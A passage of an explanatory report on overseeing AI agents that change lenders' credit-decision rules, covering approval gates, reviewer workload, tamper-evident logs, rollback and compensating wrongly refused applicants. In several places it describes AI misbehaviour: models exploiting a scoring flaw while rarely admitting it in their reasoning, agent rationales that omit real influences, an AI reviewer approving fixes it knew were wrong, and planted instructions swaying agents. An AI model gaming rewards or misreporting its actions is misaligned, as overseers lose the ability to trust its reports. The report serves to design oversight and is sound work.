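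Compliance staff receive the swap set, broken down by protected group where the law permits, and the reasons that the 500 newly refused people would be given. They reject the proposal if the refusals fall heavily on one group without a good justification, or if the refusal letters give a reason that did not cause the refusal.

The release manager receives the three approvals, the files, the 10% limit, the stop conditions and a tested method for returning to the old logic. She checks that the files are exactly the ones her colleagues approved and that the lender can withdraw them, but she makes no judgement about credit. She can refuse the release if an approval is missing or a rehearsal of the return to the old logic has failed.

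### Who approves, and what they approve

The agent that wrote a change must not be able to approve it, and the manager who asked for it should not be able to either. EU rules on banks' technology also call for independent approval. The lender has to build this separation into its permissions, so that the agent's login cannot write to the approval field. If an approver edits a proposal, someone else has to approve the edited version, because the approver is now one of its authors.

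A software fault must not create an approval. *Separating Automation Gains from Agent Contributions in AI-Assisted Model Validation* (Ahmadi Achachlouei, 2026) proposes a design in which a decision stays pending if the system fails to save it. A lender should also keep a decision pending when a reviewer misses the deadline, because the reviewer may not have looked at the change.

Files can also change between approval and release. The agent might make another correction, or a developer might merge another team's edit. The lender can detect such changes with a cryptographic fingerprint. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns files of any size into a 256-bit number, and changing a single character almost certainly produces a different number. The lender stores this number with each approval. Just before release, software outside the agent's control recalculates it from the files about to go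 live and blocks the release if the two numbers differ.

The fingerprint should cover everything that determines a decision, including the code, mappings, model parameters, reason table and settings. Suppose that the day after the validator's approval, another team changes the shared debt function so that it counts rent. The two cells that the agent edited are still the same, but under the 38% cap the lender now refuses more people than the 500 in the replay. A fingerprint of the two cells would still match, so the validator would know to repeat the replay only if the fingerprint covered the whole package.

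A lender that uses an AI agent to check proposals cannot take a fingerprint of the agent's model to confirm that it hasn't changed if the model runs on another company's servers. Han gave 32 invented financial cases, including loan applications and money-laundering alerts, to four releases of Claude Opus that spanned 185 days, with three runs per case. The most common answer to each case stayed the same through the second release, but after that it matched the original in only 29 of the 32 cases. The provider had also withdrawn a setting that reduces randomness, so nobody could rerun the old decisions under the old conditions. Han concludes that a firm should renew an agent's authority whenever the underlying model, the arrangement of agents or the stored evidence materially changes. Under that rule, a lender would need to approve each new release of the model behind a reviewing agent.

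### Gates that depend on the consequences

Requiring four people to review every corrected label would waste their time. *AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) proposes choosing the level of supervision by rating how much an AI system's output influences a decision and the consequence of a wrong decision. The consequence rating depends on the severity of the harm, its probability, and whether someone would detect the error in time. At low risk a person only monitors the system, at medium risk a person approves each output, and at high risk people make the decision themselves.

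The scheme is a proposal without an experiment behind it, and it leaves room for disagreement. Kandikatla and Radeljić put credit approval in the middle category in one passage and in the highest in their worked example. The two ratings are still useful for changes to lending software, where they might lead to gates like these:

| Change | Effect in the replay | Gates |
|---|---|---|
| Spelling corrected in an internal label | none | automatic checks |
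| Refusal phrase reworded | different letters, same decisions | compliance, release manager |
| Code for an attribute rewritten to run faster | none expected | validator, release manager |
| Minimum score moved 5 points within an approved range | some decisions change | automatic checks, with a monthly review by the policy owner |
| Minimum score lowered from 640 to 620 | 700 new approvals | all four |

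Software should sort an agent's proposed changes by their measured effect, because the agent's descriptions can mislead. A change described as a label edit, for example, might change a unit label from "dollars per year" to "dollars per month", which could let a faulty data mapping pass the unit check. If the replay of a supposed spelling correction changes even one decision, the proposal should go to the stricter approval gates.

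The number of people affected is not enough to set the level of review. Staff would notice the mistaken cap of 0.38 within hours, whereas Wells Fargo's fee error affected few people a day and lasted for years. A change whose mistakes would be hard to notice may therefore need closer review than the number of people it affects suggests.

### Approving every change or delegating some

The best reason to have a person approve every change is that people cannwrite down all their preferences in advance. The invented lender's manager asked for more approvals but said nothing about refusing 500 people who would previously have got loans. A person who sees that result can object to it even if no rule forbids it, and can answer for the decision later. But a signature does not prove that anyone examined the change. If the queue is long, reviewers may approve changes without examining them, a risk the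 OCC also warns about.

Supporters of delegation can point out that software applies the same standard to the fortieth proposal of the day as to the first. Letting software handle five-point adjustments also leaves people more time for decisions that need judgement. Han makes the related argument that firms should limit what an agent can do when they cannot trust its explanations. This remains a hypothesis, because none of Han's four studies tests it or includes a human reviewer.

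One argument against delegation is that the limits are only as good as the foresight of the people who set them. A committee might approve a range of scores while unemployment is low, and the agent might use the bottom of that range in a recession without failing any check. Han also suggests that people who stop reviewing lose the ability to do it well, which would leave them less prepared for the difficult cases the software refers to them. Because delegation moves the human decision from individual changes to the limits, a lender should send the limits through all four gates and give them an expiry date.

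How far the two positions conflict depends on the volume of changes, which the lender controls. Even the two-day policy cycle that FICO advertises would produce less than one change per working day, few enough for people to examine each one properly. Requiring human approval for any cut-off change outside a narrow approved range therefore seems feasible, provided the lender limits how many proposals its agents may submit.

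### Ten and a half minutes per proposal

Suppose the lender sets no such restriction and its agents submit 40 proposals a day. A reviewer with a seven-hour day has 420 minutes, or 10.5 minutes for each, with no breaks or meetings. Reading 30 cases from a swap set at one minute each would take almost three times as long. If a proper review takes $m$ minutes and $n$ proposals arrive each day, a gate needs

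$$R = \frac{n \times m}{420}$$

full-time reviewers. With 40 proposals at 30 minutes each, $R$ is about 2.9, so the lender needs three people at that gate alone.

Most reviewers have other work to do. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,590 people at a large software company for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* and found that the typical respondent spent 6 to 10 hours a week on reviews. If an agent made 40 proposals each day of a five-day week, a reviewer with eight hours a week would have 2.4 minutes for each.

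The number of code changes can grow faster than the number of reviewers, as happened at one software company. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of completed code changes per engineer within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 proposed changes from January 2024 to April 2026. The number of proposed changes rose to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many changes to handle. The typical change also grew, from 35 lines to 61.

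The share of changes that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. The share with a human-written review comment fell from 39% to 21%, but the share that a person approved without a comment stayed at about 50%. Almost all of the decline in human review was therefore in reviews with comments, which give some evidence that the reviewer thought about the change. A reviewer can read a change carefully and approve it without a comment, but the typical reviewer still wrote about three reviews with comments a month while roughly doubling the number of approvals without one.

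He and colleagues found no increase in the share of changes that developers later reversed. They interpret this only as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, because many defects never lead to a reversal. This limitation would be worse in lending, because developers reverse a change only when someone notices a problem, and a wrong cut-off is easy to miss. The company was also unusually enthusiastic about AI and did not make credit decisions, so its numbers do not predict results at a bank.

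The developers whom Newman and colleagues surveyed describe a similar pressure. Of those who could compare, 47% said they now more often reviewed changes less thoroughly than they wanted, while 19% said they did so less often. Authors who could not explain their own changes had become more common according to 49% and less common according to 26%. One of the 24 people interviewed said of hurried colleagues that "they want an approval, they don't want a review". Another used to check trusted colleagues' work less closely, but could no longer do that without knowing how much of the work the colleague had read.

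Most respondents believed AI had made their reviews better and faster, but those who used it found it no easier to keep up with the volume of reviews. This may be because people with the longest queues are the most likely to try it. Respondents most often named two practices as helpful: making authors check their own work before submitting it, and telling reviewers more about its purpose. A lender can adopt both by requiring an agent's proposal to pass every automatic check and state the purpose of each changed value before a person reviews it.

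### Whether reviewers catch errors

Even a reviewer with enough time may have automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little checking. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 46% of respondents who answered the question worried at least half the time that their own review was insufficient after they had relied on AI. This figure reflects respondents' impressions of their own work, and the researchers did not measure how many errors they missed. The researchers found helpful strategies for the other main problems with AI review, but none for this one.

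*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) summarises an experiment in which expert developers received reviews written by a language model. The reviews redirected the experts' attention. They found more minor problems but no additional serious ones, and they saved no time. At the invented lender, a validator who receives an AI review listing two badly named fields and a missing comment might fix all three and never ask about the 500 new refusals.

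Counts of review activity cannot replace this kind of measurement, because extra rounds of review could mean that reviewers are more careful or that the code has more faults. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated code than for human-written code. He et al. found no such increase at their company, although changes labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer to complete after a person first reviewed them.

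An AI reviewer can also identify an error and still approve the change. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) tested Claude 5.5 models on software fixes that looked plausible but were wrong. In one setting, the Haiku model accepted 28 wrong fixes, and 16 of those reviews named the defect. The model may have treated the missing behaviour as something the task did not require. A lender that reads only the verdict would miss the warning, so its software should hold any approval that comes with an unresolved concern until a person has read it.

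A lender can test its reviewers by planting faulty proposals in the queue and blocking them from release. Catching every one of a few planted errors is weak evidence that reviewers rarely miss any. Ahmadi Achachlouei calculates that, at 95% confidence, 12 catches in a row are still consistent with a miss rate of about 22%, and that lowering this limit to 1% takes 299 in a row. At one planted error a week, that would take almost six years. The calculation also assumes independent tests, so 12 versions of the same unit error would not count as 12 tests.

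### What an agent adds to model validation

A lender might give part of the validator's work to an agent. Comparing the agent with a person who works by hand would overstate the agent's benefit, because some of the improvement comes from digital records and automatic tests. Ahmadi Achachlouei separates these effects by comparing two systems: a fixed workflow that runs required tests without any language model, and the same workflow plus one task for an agent. The agent gets credit for detecting a fault only if the fixed workflow has not already reported it.

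The test material is six versions of an artificial credit scorecard, with five faults among them. The fixed workflow compares the deployed scorecard with a reference version on 40 inputs and reports three faults. The first is a wrong weight, which gives an applicant using 90% of her available credit a score of 561 instead of 536, above the minimum of 550. The second puts people who use exactly 80% of their credit into the wrong band. This raises their scores by 11.5 points but leaves them below the minimum, so comparing decisions alone would not reveal it. The third is that the test plan has no test for exactly 80% credit use.

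The workflow does not report the other two cases. In one, a developer calls the model's predictions acceptable even though one segment of borrowers had 45 defaults where the model expected 20. In the other, a study of the districts where applicants live omits how the districts relate to different groups and how the district feature affects who gets selected.

No language model took part in the evaluation. Ahmadi Achachlouei instead wrote five scripts with known behaviour to see whether the scoring could tell them apart:

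| Script | Faults found, of 5 | Faults found beyond the workflow, of 2 | Other errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the ideal answers | 5 | 2 | none |
| Repeats the workflow's findings | 3 | 0 | none |
| Escalates every case | 3 | 0 | 12 unnecessary actions |
| Reports harmless differences as defects | 3 | 0 | false alarms on 9 of 14 harmless items |
| Believes the developer | 3 | 0 | endorses all 3 false claims |

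The four flawed scripts score the same on the usual measures. Each finds three of the five faults and handles four of the six versions correctly, but the workflow had already found those three faults. Only the stricter scoring shows that the scripts detect no additional faults and that three of them create extra work or risk.

Ahmadi Achachlouei then added an automatic check of defaults in each segment, so that the workflow reported the 45 defaults. With this check in place, the unchanged script that repeats the workflow's findings now found four faults and handled five versions correctly. A bank that upgraded its automatic tests and introduced an agent in the same month could easily attribute this improvement to the agent.

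The study also calculates how many hours an agent must save to pay for itself. If $C$ is the fixed cost, $N$ the number of validations, $c$ the additional cost of each one apart from staff time, and $r$ the hourly cost of staff, the break-even saving per validation is

$$h^* = \frac{C/N + c}{r}$$

If the agent has a fixed cost of $100,000 plus $100 per validation, and staff cost $150 an hour, it has to save about 67 hours on each of 10 validations, or 14 hours on each of 50, to break even. Time staff spend checking and correcting its work reduces the saving.

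The scripts and correct answers have the same author, so the results show that the scoring works on known behaviour, but not whether a real agent would help. Ahmadi Achachlouei proposes a pilot with 24 outputs from one model, scored by two validators who do not know which system produced them. Earlier versions of the evaluation passed all of their own tests despite containing nine flaws, one of which gave credit to any answer in the correct format, whatever it claimed. Until someone runs the pilot, a lender with limited money would probably do better to add fixed checks first, since their contribution is easier to verify.

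### Checks that share a mistake

Another limitation of the scorecard study is that the reference and deployed scorecards come from the same author and specification. Both could contain the same misunderstanding, which a comparison would not detect. Most approval systems have this limitation, and several gates can fail together because of one misunderstanding.

Suppose three checks miss 20%, 30% and 10% of faulty changes. If their misses are independent, the share that gets past all three is

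$$0.2 \times 0.3 \times 0.1 = 0.006$$

or 6 in every 1,000 faulty changes. Now suppose that 50 of the 1,000 come from a misread requirement that all three checks take for granted. All three miss those 50. To keep the same overall miss rates, they must also miss 150, 250 and 50 of the other 950. If those misses are independent, about 2 more changes get past all three, which makes 52 in total, almost nine times as many as before. In the worst case, the other two checks miss everything that the best one misses, and 100 faulty changes get through.

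Each check has the same miss rate in all these cases, so a lender that tests the checks separately cannot tell whether 6 or 100 faulty changes in 1,000 will get through.

Such a failure could occur if the agent wrongly summarises the committee's sentence about the 38% cap as "limit all applicants to 38%". If the validator and the compliance staff work from this summary, they will each find that the change does what it should. The policy owner may approve it too if she reads the summary instead of the original. Reviewers at every gate should therefore see the committee's own words. The policy owner can also write down the effect she expects before she sees the results. If she writes "no new refusals" and a replay shows 500, the result will contradict her prediction, however convincing the agent's explanation is.

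An AI agent that reviews another agent's work is especially likely to share its mistakes. The two may use the same model and read the same policy documents, so a planted instruction could influence both. Some teams deliberately give them the same guidance. One developer told Newman and colleagues that he wanted people to write code using the review agents' instructions. Sharing instructions keeps the work consistent, but an error in them affects both the change and its review. Other developers had found that several agents sometimes caught the same problems.

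Reviewing code with models from different companies may help less than a lender would hope. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) tested Claude on five textbook programming errors, such as a mistake in the leap-year rule, and it caught all of them in every run. The paper also tested code that was wrong only by the conventions of a particular field. One program divided an insurance premium by 365 days regardless of the actual number of days, and another used the wrong method to estimate interest rates between two known points. Detection of these errors ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on how much the code revealed about the convention, and a panel of models from different families showed a similar range. Lenders have many conventions of this kind, such as whether a loan counts as in default after 60 days or 90, and a second model cannot reliably supply them if nobody has specified them.

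Agreement among agents can also hide a loss of judgement. Han compared a single agent with a group of ten, using the same small model with the randomness setting at zero. Each gave the same decisions whenever Han repeated the test, but the two agreed on only 16 of 32 invented cases. Han then tested 32 real credit applications, of which an earlier statistical model had approved 10, referred 10 and refused 12. With 50 agents and normal randomness, one model refused 30 of the applications and a larger one referred 30. A single agent without randomness repeated its answers word for word and approved all 32.

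Han's agents judged applicants rather than rule changes, and most of these tests used models much weaker than the best available. The results are still a reason not to choose an AI reviewer for its consistency, because a reviewer that approves everything is perfectly consistent. Submitting changes with planted errors would quickly expose such a reviewer.

Planted errors can also show whether the gates tend to miss the same errors, if the lender sends the same planted errors to every gate and each reviewer works alone. With 100 planted errors and the miss rates above, independent gates would all miss the same error less than once on average. They would share three or more misses by chance only about 2% of the time, so a lender that finds that many should look for a common cause, such as a summary that every reviewer read. But the planted errors will not include a misreading that everyone at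 the lender shares.

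## Records, reversal and repair

If everyone at the lender shares a misreading, the first sign of it may be a complaint. Suppose the invented lender's committee meant the 38% cap only for people with scores from 620 to 639. The agent applied it to everyone, the change passed every gate, and the lender released it to all applicants. The lender now refuses the applicant with a score of 655 and a ratio of 41%, and she asks why. To answer, the lender has to know which rule led to the refusal and where that rule came from. It also has to find everyone else the rule affected.

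### From one refusal to the change behind it

The lender needs a record of each change and a record of each decision, and both must include the version number of the decision logic. For example, if the agent's edit turns version 7 into version 8, the record of that edit and the record of every decision made with the new logic must include the number 8.

| Change record for version 8 | Decision record for the applicant |
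|---|---|
| The manager's request and the committee's sentence | Application number, date and time |
| The agent, its language model and their versions | Score 655, monthly income $4,000, monthly debt payments $1,640 |
| The agent's instructions and the documents it read | Calculated ratio of 41% |
| Every tool action, in order | Logic version 8, with its fingerprint |
| Minimum score 640 to 620, maximum ratio 43% to 38% | Refusal, and the row that caused it |
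| Test, replay and shadow results | Reason given: debt payments too high relative to income |
| Each approval, with name, time and fingerprint | Copy of the notice |

An auditor starts with the decision record, which shows the version and the row used to refuse the applicant. The auditor then uses the version to find the change record, which shows the old cap, who approved the new one, and the committee's original words.

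Version 8 contains two changes, so the auditor still has to find out which one caused the refusal. The engine approves her stored application with the new minimum score of 620 and the old cap of 43%, but refuses it with the old minimum of 640 and the new cap of 38%, so the cap is the cause. If each change would have caused a refusal on its own, the auditor would have to undo both to get an approval.

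The change record should also include the permissions the agent held at the time of each action, as *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends, because they may have changed since. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *OCC's AI Examiner Framework* (2026) says that a bank may need activity records and a statement of the agent's purpose to judge whether the agent stayed within its authority. If one agent chose the cut-offs and another edited the table, the record also needs an entry for the handover. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) includes such entries in "decision–action lineage", a chain that runs from the source data to the effects of an action.

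### What a hash chain can prove

These records are of little use if someone can secretly alter them. An append-only log accepts new entries and offers no way to edit old ones. A person who controls the underlying database may still be able to change old entries, but a hash chain makes such changes detectable.

*aiAuthZ* (2026), a system that controls which tools an agent may use, gives each log entry a sequence number. It then calculates a hash from that number, the contents of the entry and the hash of the entry before:

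$$h_i = \text{SHA-256}(h_{i-1},\, i,\, m_i)$$

Here $m_i$ is the content of entry $i$, and the first entry uses a fixed starting value in place of an earlier hash. Suppose entry 51 records that the agent changed the cap to 38, and someone later edits the entry to read 40. A checking program recalculates the hash of entry 51 and reports a break because the result differs from the stored hash. If the person also replaces the stored hash, the new hash doesn't match the copy in entry 52. Deleting entry 51 leaves a gap in the numbering.

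An intruder can avoid all these alarms by recalculating every hash from entry 51 to the end, which produces a valid chain with false contents. The lender therefore needs to regularly copy the latest hash somewhere the intruder cannot alter, such as storage that blocks overwriting. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) uses a blockchain for this. A rewritten chain will then not match the copied hash. But if the lender copies the hash only at midnight, someone can still rewrite the day's entries that evening.

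Even an intact hash chain proves only that the entries have not changed since the last outside copy. They may have been false or incomplete from the start. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) cites an experiment with 28 planted omissions and false entries in a log that an agent's own software kept. A hash chain over that log flagged none of them, while a log kept outside the software flagged all 28. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, although at 95% confidence the outside log's miss rate could still be as high as about 10%.

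It is also easier to prove that an agent broke its limits than that it kept to them. To prove a violation, the lender needs only one authentic log entry showing that the agent edited the shared debt function and a complete list of the agent's permissions showing that it wasn't allowed to. The absence of such an entry proves nothing unless the log would have captured every edit. The lender can make the log more complete by routing all the agent's actions through a gateway, a separate program that writes the log and that the agent cannot bypass.

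Software can also check the log against the files. For example, it can apply the logged edits to version 7 in order, then compare the fingerprint of the result with that of version 8. If the two match, the log accounts for the whole difference between the versions. This check needs no language model, but it misses actions that leave the files unchanged, such as reading an applicant's record.

### The agent's account of its reasons

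FINOS, a foundation for open-source software in finance, says a system must record the tools, inputs and "rationale" behind each agent action. The agent's language model generates the rationale as text, which may leave out what actually influenced the action.

*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) tested whether models' written reasoning mentions what influenced their answers. The researchers gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one answer. When the models switched to the suggested answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1's did so 39% of the time. In another experiment, the researchers trained models on tasks where a scoring flaw rewarded wrong answers. The models exploited the flaw in more than 99% of cases but,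 in most of the tasks, mentioned it in their reasoning less than 2% of the time.

These models are old now, and written reasoning can still be informative despite this result. METR found later in 2025 that the models' reasoning almost always revealed a hint when it was too complicated to use without working through it in writing. Changing two numbers probably takes little working out, so an agent's explanation of such an edit deserves less trust than its explanation of a long calculation.

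Suppose the agent writes that it chose 38% "to keep the default rate stable", but the tool log records that just before the edit it opened an old draft policy containing that figure. The tool log is better evidence, though it doesn't establish why the agent chose the figure either. The lender should keep the explanation as a lead for investigators, labelled as the agent's own statement.

### Exact replays and variable reruns

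A lender can reproduce a decision exactly if it has kept the inputs, the version of the decision logic, the supporting software and the application date. Microsoft's *AGT Audit and Compliance Specification*, which covers records of agents' actions, similarly provides for reconstructing the full context of a single decision on demand. An agent given the same context may still act differently.

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so an agent given the same instruction twice might apply a cap to every borrower on Monday and only to new borrowers on Tuesday. The provider may also have updated or withdrawn the model since the first run. According to Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026), the OCC recognises that validating a system once may not be enough if its outputs vary or its behaviour changes with updates and prompts.

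Rerunning the agent can help estimate how often the mistake would recur, but it cannot establish what the agent did the first time. If the lender gives it the committee's sentence 20 times and it applies the cap to everyone in 14 of those runs, the sentence is probably ambiguous, and another agent could easily misread it too. If the mistake never recurs, the original agent may have read something that the test left out. According to the software blog tianpan.co (2026), without the full context, including retrieved documents and tool outputs, nobody can reconstruct what information an agent had when it acted.

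### How CredWise restricts its agents

CredWise, a research prototype from September 2026, is a useful example of restriction and record-keeping in lending. It assesses applicants but leaves the decision to a human reviewer, and it does not change lending software.

CredWise routes each request by type, sending policy questions to a search of the policy document and questions about the loan portfolio to a database. The database component has read-only access to approved tables. It blocks requests that contain several commands, which could hide a deletion behind a harmless question. The system keeps the model's prediction, the policy passages, the database results and the summary separate so that reviewers do not mistake generated text for a prediction or a rule.

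Tiwari also stores the model, the data preparation, the probability adjustment and the cut-off as separate files, and reloads them to check that they give the same outputs. Separate files help an auditor tell whether a probability has been adjusted. For one applicant, the model's raw probability of default was 0.90 and the adjusted one was 0.61. If the record contained only one unlabelled probability, an auditor comparing it with a later run could mistake the adjustment for a change in the model.

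In a small evaluation, CredWise sent 43 of 45 requests to the right component and answered all six database questions correctly. The best search method ranked the right policy section first for 26 of 28 questions. Tiwari tested the complete package on only one applicant. The six correct database answers are consistent with a failure rate as high as 39%, so they are weak evidence of safety on a lender's live database.

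On loans from 2018, the model wrongly predicted default for 34% of the borrowers who repaid, and good records do not make its predictions more accurate. Tiwari describes no tamper-evident log. A lender that adapted the design for an agent that edits rules would need one, because the agent would need more than read-only access.

### How long to keep the records

Regulation B, which implements the main US law against discrimination in lending, requires a lender to keep a consumer's application for 25 months after notifying her of its decision. The lender must also keep the information it used to evaluate her and the reasons it gave. For most business applications, the period is 12 months. A lender that learns it is under investigation must keep the records until the matter ends.

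The EU's AI Act sets a shorter minimum for automatic logs. Once its duties for high-risk systems apply, providers and users of such systems must keep the logs under their control for at least six months. AI systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness count as high-risk, and financial institutions must keep the logs with the records that financial law already requires. It is less clear whether the duty covers an agent that only edits the credit decision rules. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* points out that the Act's logging article does not specify which records would settle a dispute or who should write them.

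Keeping agent logs for six months or credit applications for 25 months may not be long enough to investigate a bad change. A mistaken cut-off may take two years to show up in defaults, by which time a lender that kept its agent's logs for six months would have deleted them. Wells Fargo's fee error lasted about seven years, so a bank that deleted applications after 25 months could not have identified most of the people affected by such an error. Applicants generally have five years to sue for discrimination under the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which is another reason for lenders to keep records longer.

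Privacy law, however, restricts record-keeping. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limits personal data to what a purpose requires and limits how long a company can keep it in identifiable form. Agent logs make compliance harder because they can collect personal details that nobody intended to store. Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026) lists sensitive information in prompts and logs among the risks that the OCC highlights.

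The lender can reduce the conflict by keeping applicants' details out of change records. It can then keep those records for as long as any loan made under the rule is outstanding, and delete decision records sooner. It can also encrypt personal details and later make them unreadable without breaking the hash chain. *aiAuthZ* clears the encrypted contents of old entries, keeps the entries, and adds a new entry recording the deletion. The chain remains valid because its hashes cover a digest (a hash of the contents) instead of the encrypted data.

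A digest can still reveal a short value. If it covers only a credit score from 300 to 850, anyone can calculate the 551 possible digests and see which one matches. The lender can prevent this by combining the score with a long random number before calculating the digest, and deleting that number along with the details.

Deleting records, however, can limit which errors a lender is able to repair. If the lender keeps applicants' scores and ratios but deletes their bureau files, it can still find the people affected by an incorrect cap, but not those whose missed payments the software misdated. If it also deletes their identities, it cannot compensate them for either error. A lender therefore has to decide which errors it wants to be able to repair before it sets a deletion date.

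### Stopping the agent and restoring the old logic

After the lender stops the agent, the engine keeps running version 8, so it still applies the 38% cap and refuses about 17 people a day who should get loans. The lender has to stop both the agent and version 8, but restoring the earlier logic is more urgent because these refusals are harming applicants.

An ordinary outage alarm would not help, because the engine is running and answering quickly. Greenberg Traurig advises banks to plan for "incorrect operation, not just outages". To stop the agent, staff should use software it cannot control to revoke its login, cancel its waiting proposals and scheduled jobs, and check whether it started any other agents. They also need to copy its prompts, logs and working files before anyone cleans up. *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework*, in the National Law Review, likewise advises banks to make sure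 they can suspend agents, revoke their access and preserve their records.

The simplest way to restore the logic is to reinstate all of version 7, but this can cause new errors if something else has changed in the meantime. Suppose another team has switched the income field from monthly to annual amounts and updated the mapping to match. Version 7 contains the old mapping, so it would treat annual income as monthly and make every ratio far too low. The lender should therefore rehearse the rollback before the first release and again with current data.

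A hurried reversal can make a software failure worse, as it did at the trading firm Knight Capital in 2012. The firm had installed new code on seven of its eight servers, and old code on the eighth began sending unintended orders. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the other seven, which caused those servers to send unintended orders too. The firm lost more than $460 million from about 45 minutes of trading. Darapaneni and colleagues include the case among their real-world failures.

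If version 7 is not safe to restore, the lender can have a person review applicants with scores of at least 640 and ratios above 38% and up to 43%. That is about 17 cases a day, which a small team could handle. After either step, staff should check new decision records to confirm that every server has stopped applying the wrong cap.

### Finding the people affected

Suppose the lender discovers the mistake after ten days. If its applicants resemble those in the replay, the totals are roughly as follows:

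| | Full release | 10% release |
|---|---|---|
| Applications the new logic decided | 3,333 | 333 |
| People it newly refused | 167 | 17 |
| People it newly approved | 233 | 23 |

The lender selects every version 8 decision record and runs the stored inputs through a corrected version, in which the 38% cap applies only to scores from 620 to 639 and the 43% cap still applies to everyone else. After a full release, the corrected version should approve the 167 people whom version 8 newly refused. It also approves the 233 new borrowers, whom the committee wanted to accept. Restoring version 7 would mean refusing future applicants like those 233, so it is only a temporary measure until the corrected version has passed its tests and gates.

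The comparison must cover reasons as well as decisions, because a search for changed decisions alone would miss some affected applicants. For example, an applicant with a score of 600 and a ratio of 40% fails under both versions because of her score. But version 8 also counts her ratio against her, so her letter may include a reason that the committee never intended.

Rerunning stored applications will miss people who never submitted one. A broker may have told a client not to apply because of the new cap, or an applicant may have seen a warning on the form and given up. Stored inputs can also be wrong. If a credit score were wrong, as at Equifax, rerunning the decision with the same score would repeat the mistake, so the lender would need a corrected score.

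The replay provides a rough check on the search. If 5% of applicants are expected to be newly refused, the number in a group of 3,333 will usually be between about 142 and 192. If the search finds only 90, it has probably missed some records, perhaps from one server or product, or the mix of applicants has changed.

### Reassessment, corrected notices and compensation

Restoring the old rule does not reverse the 167 refusals. The lender should reassess these people using the information from their original applications, because the mistaken refusals may have changed their finances.

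Suppose the applicant with a ratio of 41% had asked for $3,000 over three years at 12% interest, which would have cost about $100 a month. After the refusal, she borrowed the money elsewhere at 24% and now pays about $118 a month. Her total monthly debt payments have risen to $1,758, or 43.9% of her income. If the lender asks her to apply again, she will exceed even the original 43% cap because of the loan she took out after the lender's mistake.

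The lender could instead approve her on her original details and offer a loan that pays off the expensive one. It still has to check that she can afford the new loan, since she may also have lost income. When it calculates her ratio, it should leave out the debt that the new loan would replace, which brings the ratio back to 41%.

She also needs a corrected notice that withdraws the wrong reason and tells her what the lender will do. People whose refusals stand but whose letters gave a wrong reason need a corrected notice too. The lender's staff must also mark the mistaken refusals as errors in its records. Otherwise the engine could count the refusal against her next application, and a scoring model fitted to past decisions could learn to repeat the error.

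Compensation should put a wrongly refused borrower, as far as money can, where she would have been if the lender had approved her. If she took a loan elsewhere that costs about $18 a month more, the extra interest adds up to $650 over three years. If a new loan from the original lender replaces it after two months, the extra interest is only about $60, plus any fees. The loss is harder to measure for someone who could not borrow at all and, for example, lost work because she could not repair her car. The lender could pay everyone affected a fixed sum and let people claim more if they lost more. Paying automatically is better than waiting for claims, since some people will not open a letter inviting them to claim.

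The law may not require all of this. A lender can generally choose a 38% cap, so applying one by mistake does not necessarily break credit law. But discriminating or giving applicants the wrong reasons for a refusal could break it, and the CFPB treated Equifax's release of test code as an unfair practice.

Loans already made need a different remedy, because restoring the old rule would not cancel their contracts. If the mistake had been a cap so high that the software approved people who could not afford their loans, the lender could contact those borrowers before they miss a payment and offer to lower their payments or waive interest and fees.

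The OCC's framework suggests that after an AI error a bank may identify everyone affected, assess the harm to each person and have someone independent verify that the repair is complete, according to Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026). The verifier should check the people the lender left out as well as those it paid. Of the 3,333 applicants, 3,166 would not be on the list of mistaken refusals. Even if a random check of 300 of them found no errors, about 30 people could still have been missed. Software can replay all 3,333 applications quickly, so a second team should write its own search for mistaken refusals and compare its list with the original name by name.

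## Refusal reasons and discrimination law after a change

After any change to lending software, even one that works as intended, the lender has to check that its refusal letters still give the true reasons and that the new refusals do not discriminate. A lender that reverses a bad rule and compensates applicants may still have broken the law.

### How an engine produces reasons

The reason table can link a failed rule directly to a phrase, but a scoring model has no single failed rule, so the lender has to work out which inputs lowered the applicant's score the most. The official commentary on Regulation B allows the lender to compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average for people who scored at or just above the minimum. The lender then gives the factors with the largest shortfalls as the reasons for refusal.

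When a lender finds refusal reasons by comparing an applicant's points with the average for people who barely pass, changing the minimum score can change the reasons even if the scoring formula stays the same. Suppose the minimum is 640 and an applicant scores 610, including 20 points for her credit card use and 25 for the length of her credit history. People who barely pass average 45 and 40 points, so her shortfalls are 25 and 15, and card use is her main reason. If the lender lowers the minimum to 620, she has to be compared with people who barely pass at 620. If they average 32 and 39 points, her shortfalls are 12 and 14, and the length of her history becomes the main reason. An agent that edits only the minimum score would leave the old averages in place.

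The invented lender's new cap could cause a cruder error. The old rules would have approved an applicant with a score of 700 and a ratio of 40%, but the new ones refuse her because of her ratio. Suppose the reason table identifies rules by row number, and the agent inserted the cap above the score test. The cap now has the score test's old row number, so the engine sends the reason "credit score too low" to everyone who fails the cap. Her letter is false because her score is 80 points above the new minimum. If she earns $4,000 a month, she could meet the cap by cutting her monthly debt payments from $1,600 to $1,520, but the letter gives her reason to work on her score instead.

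### What a US notice must say

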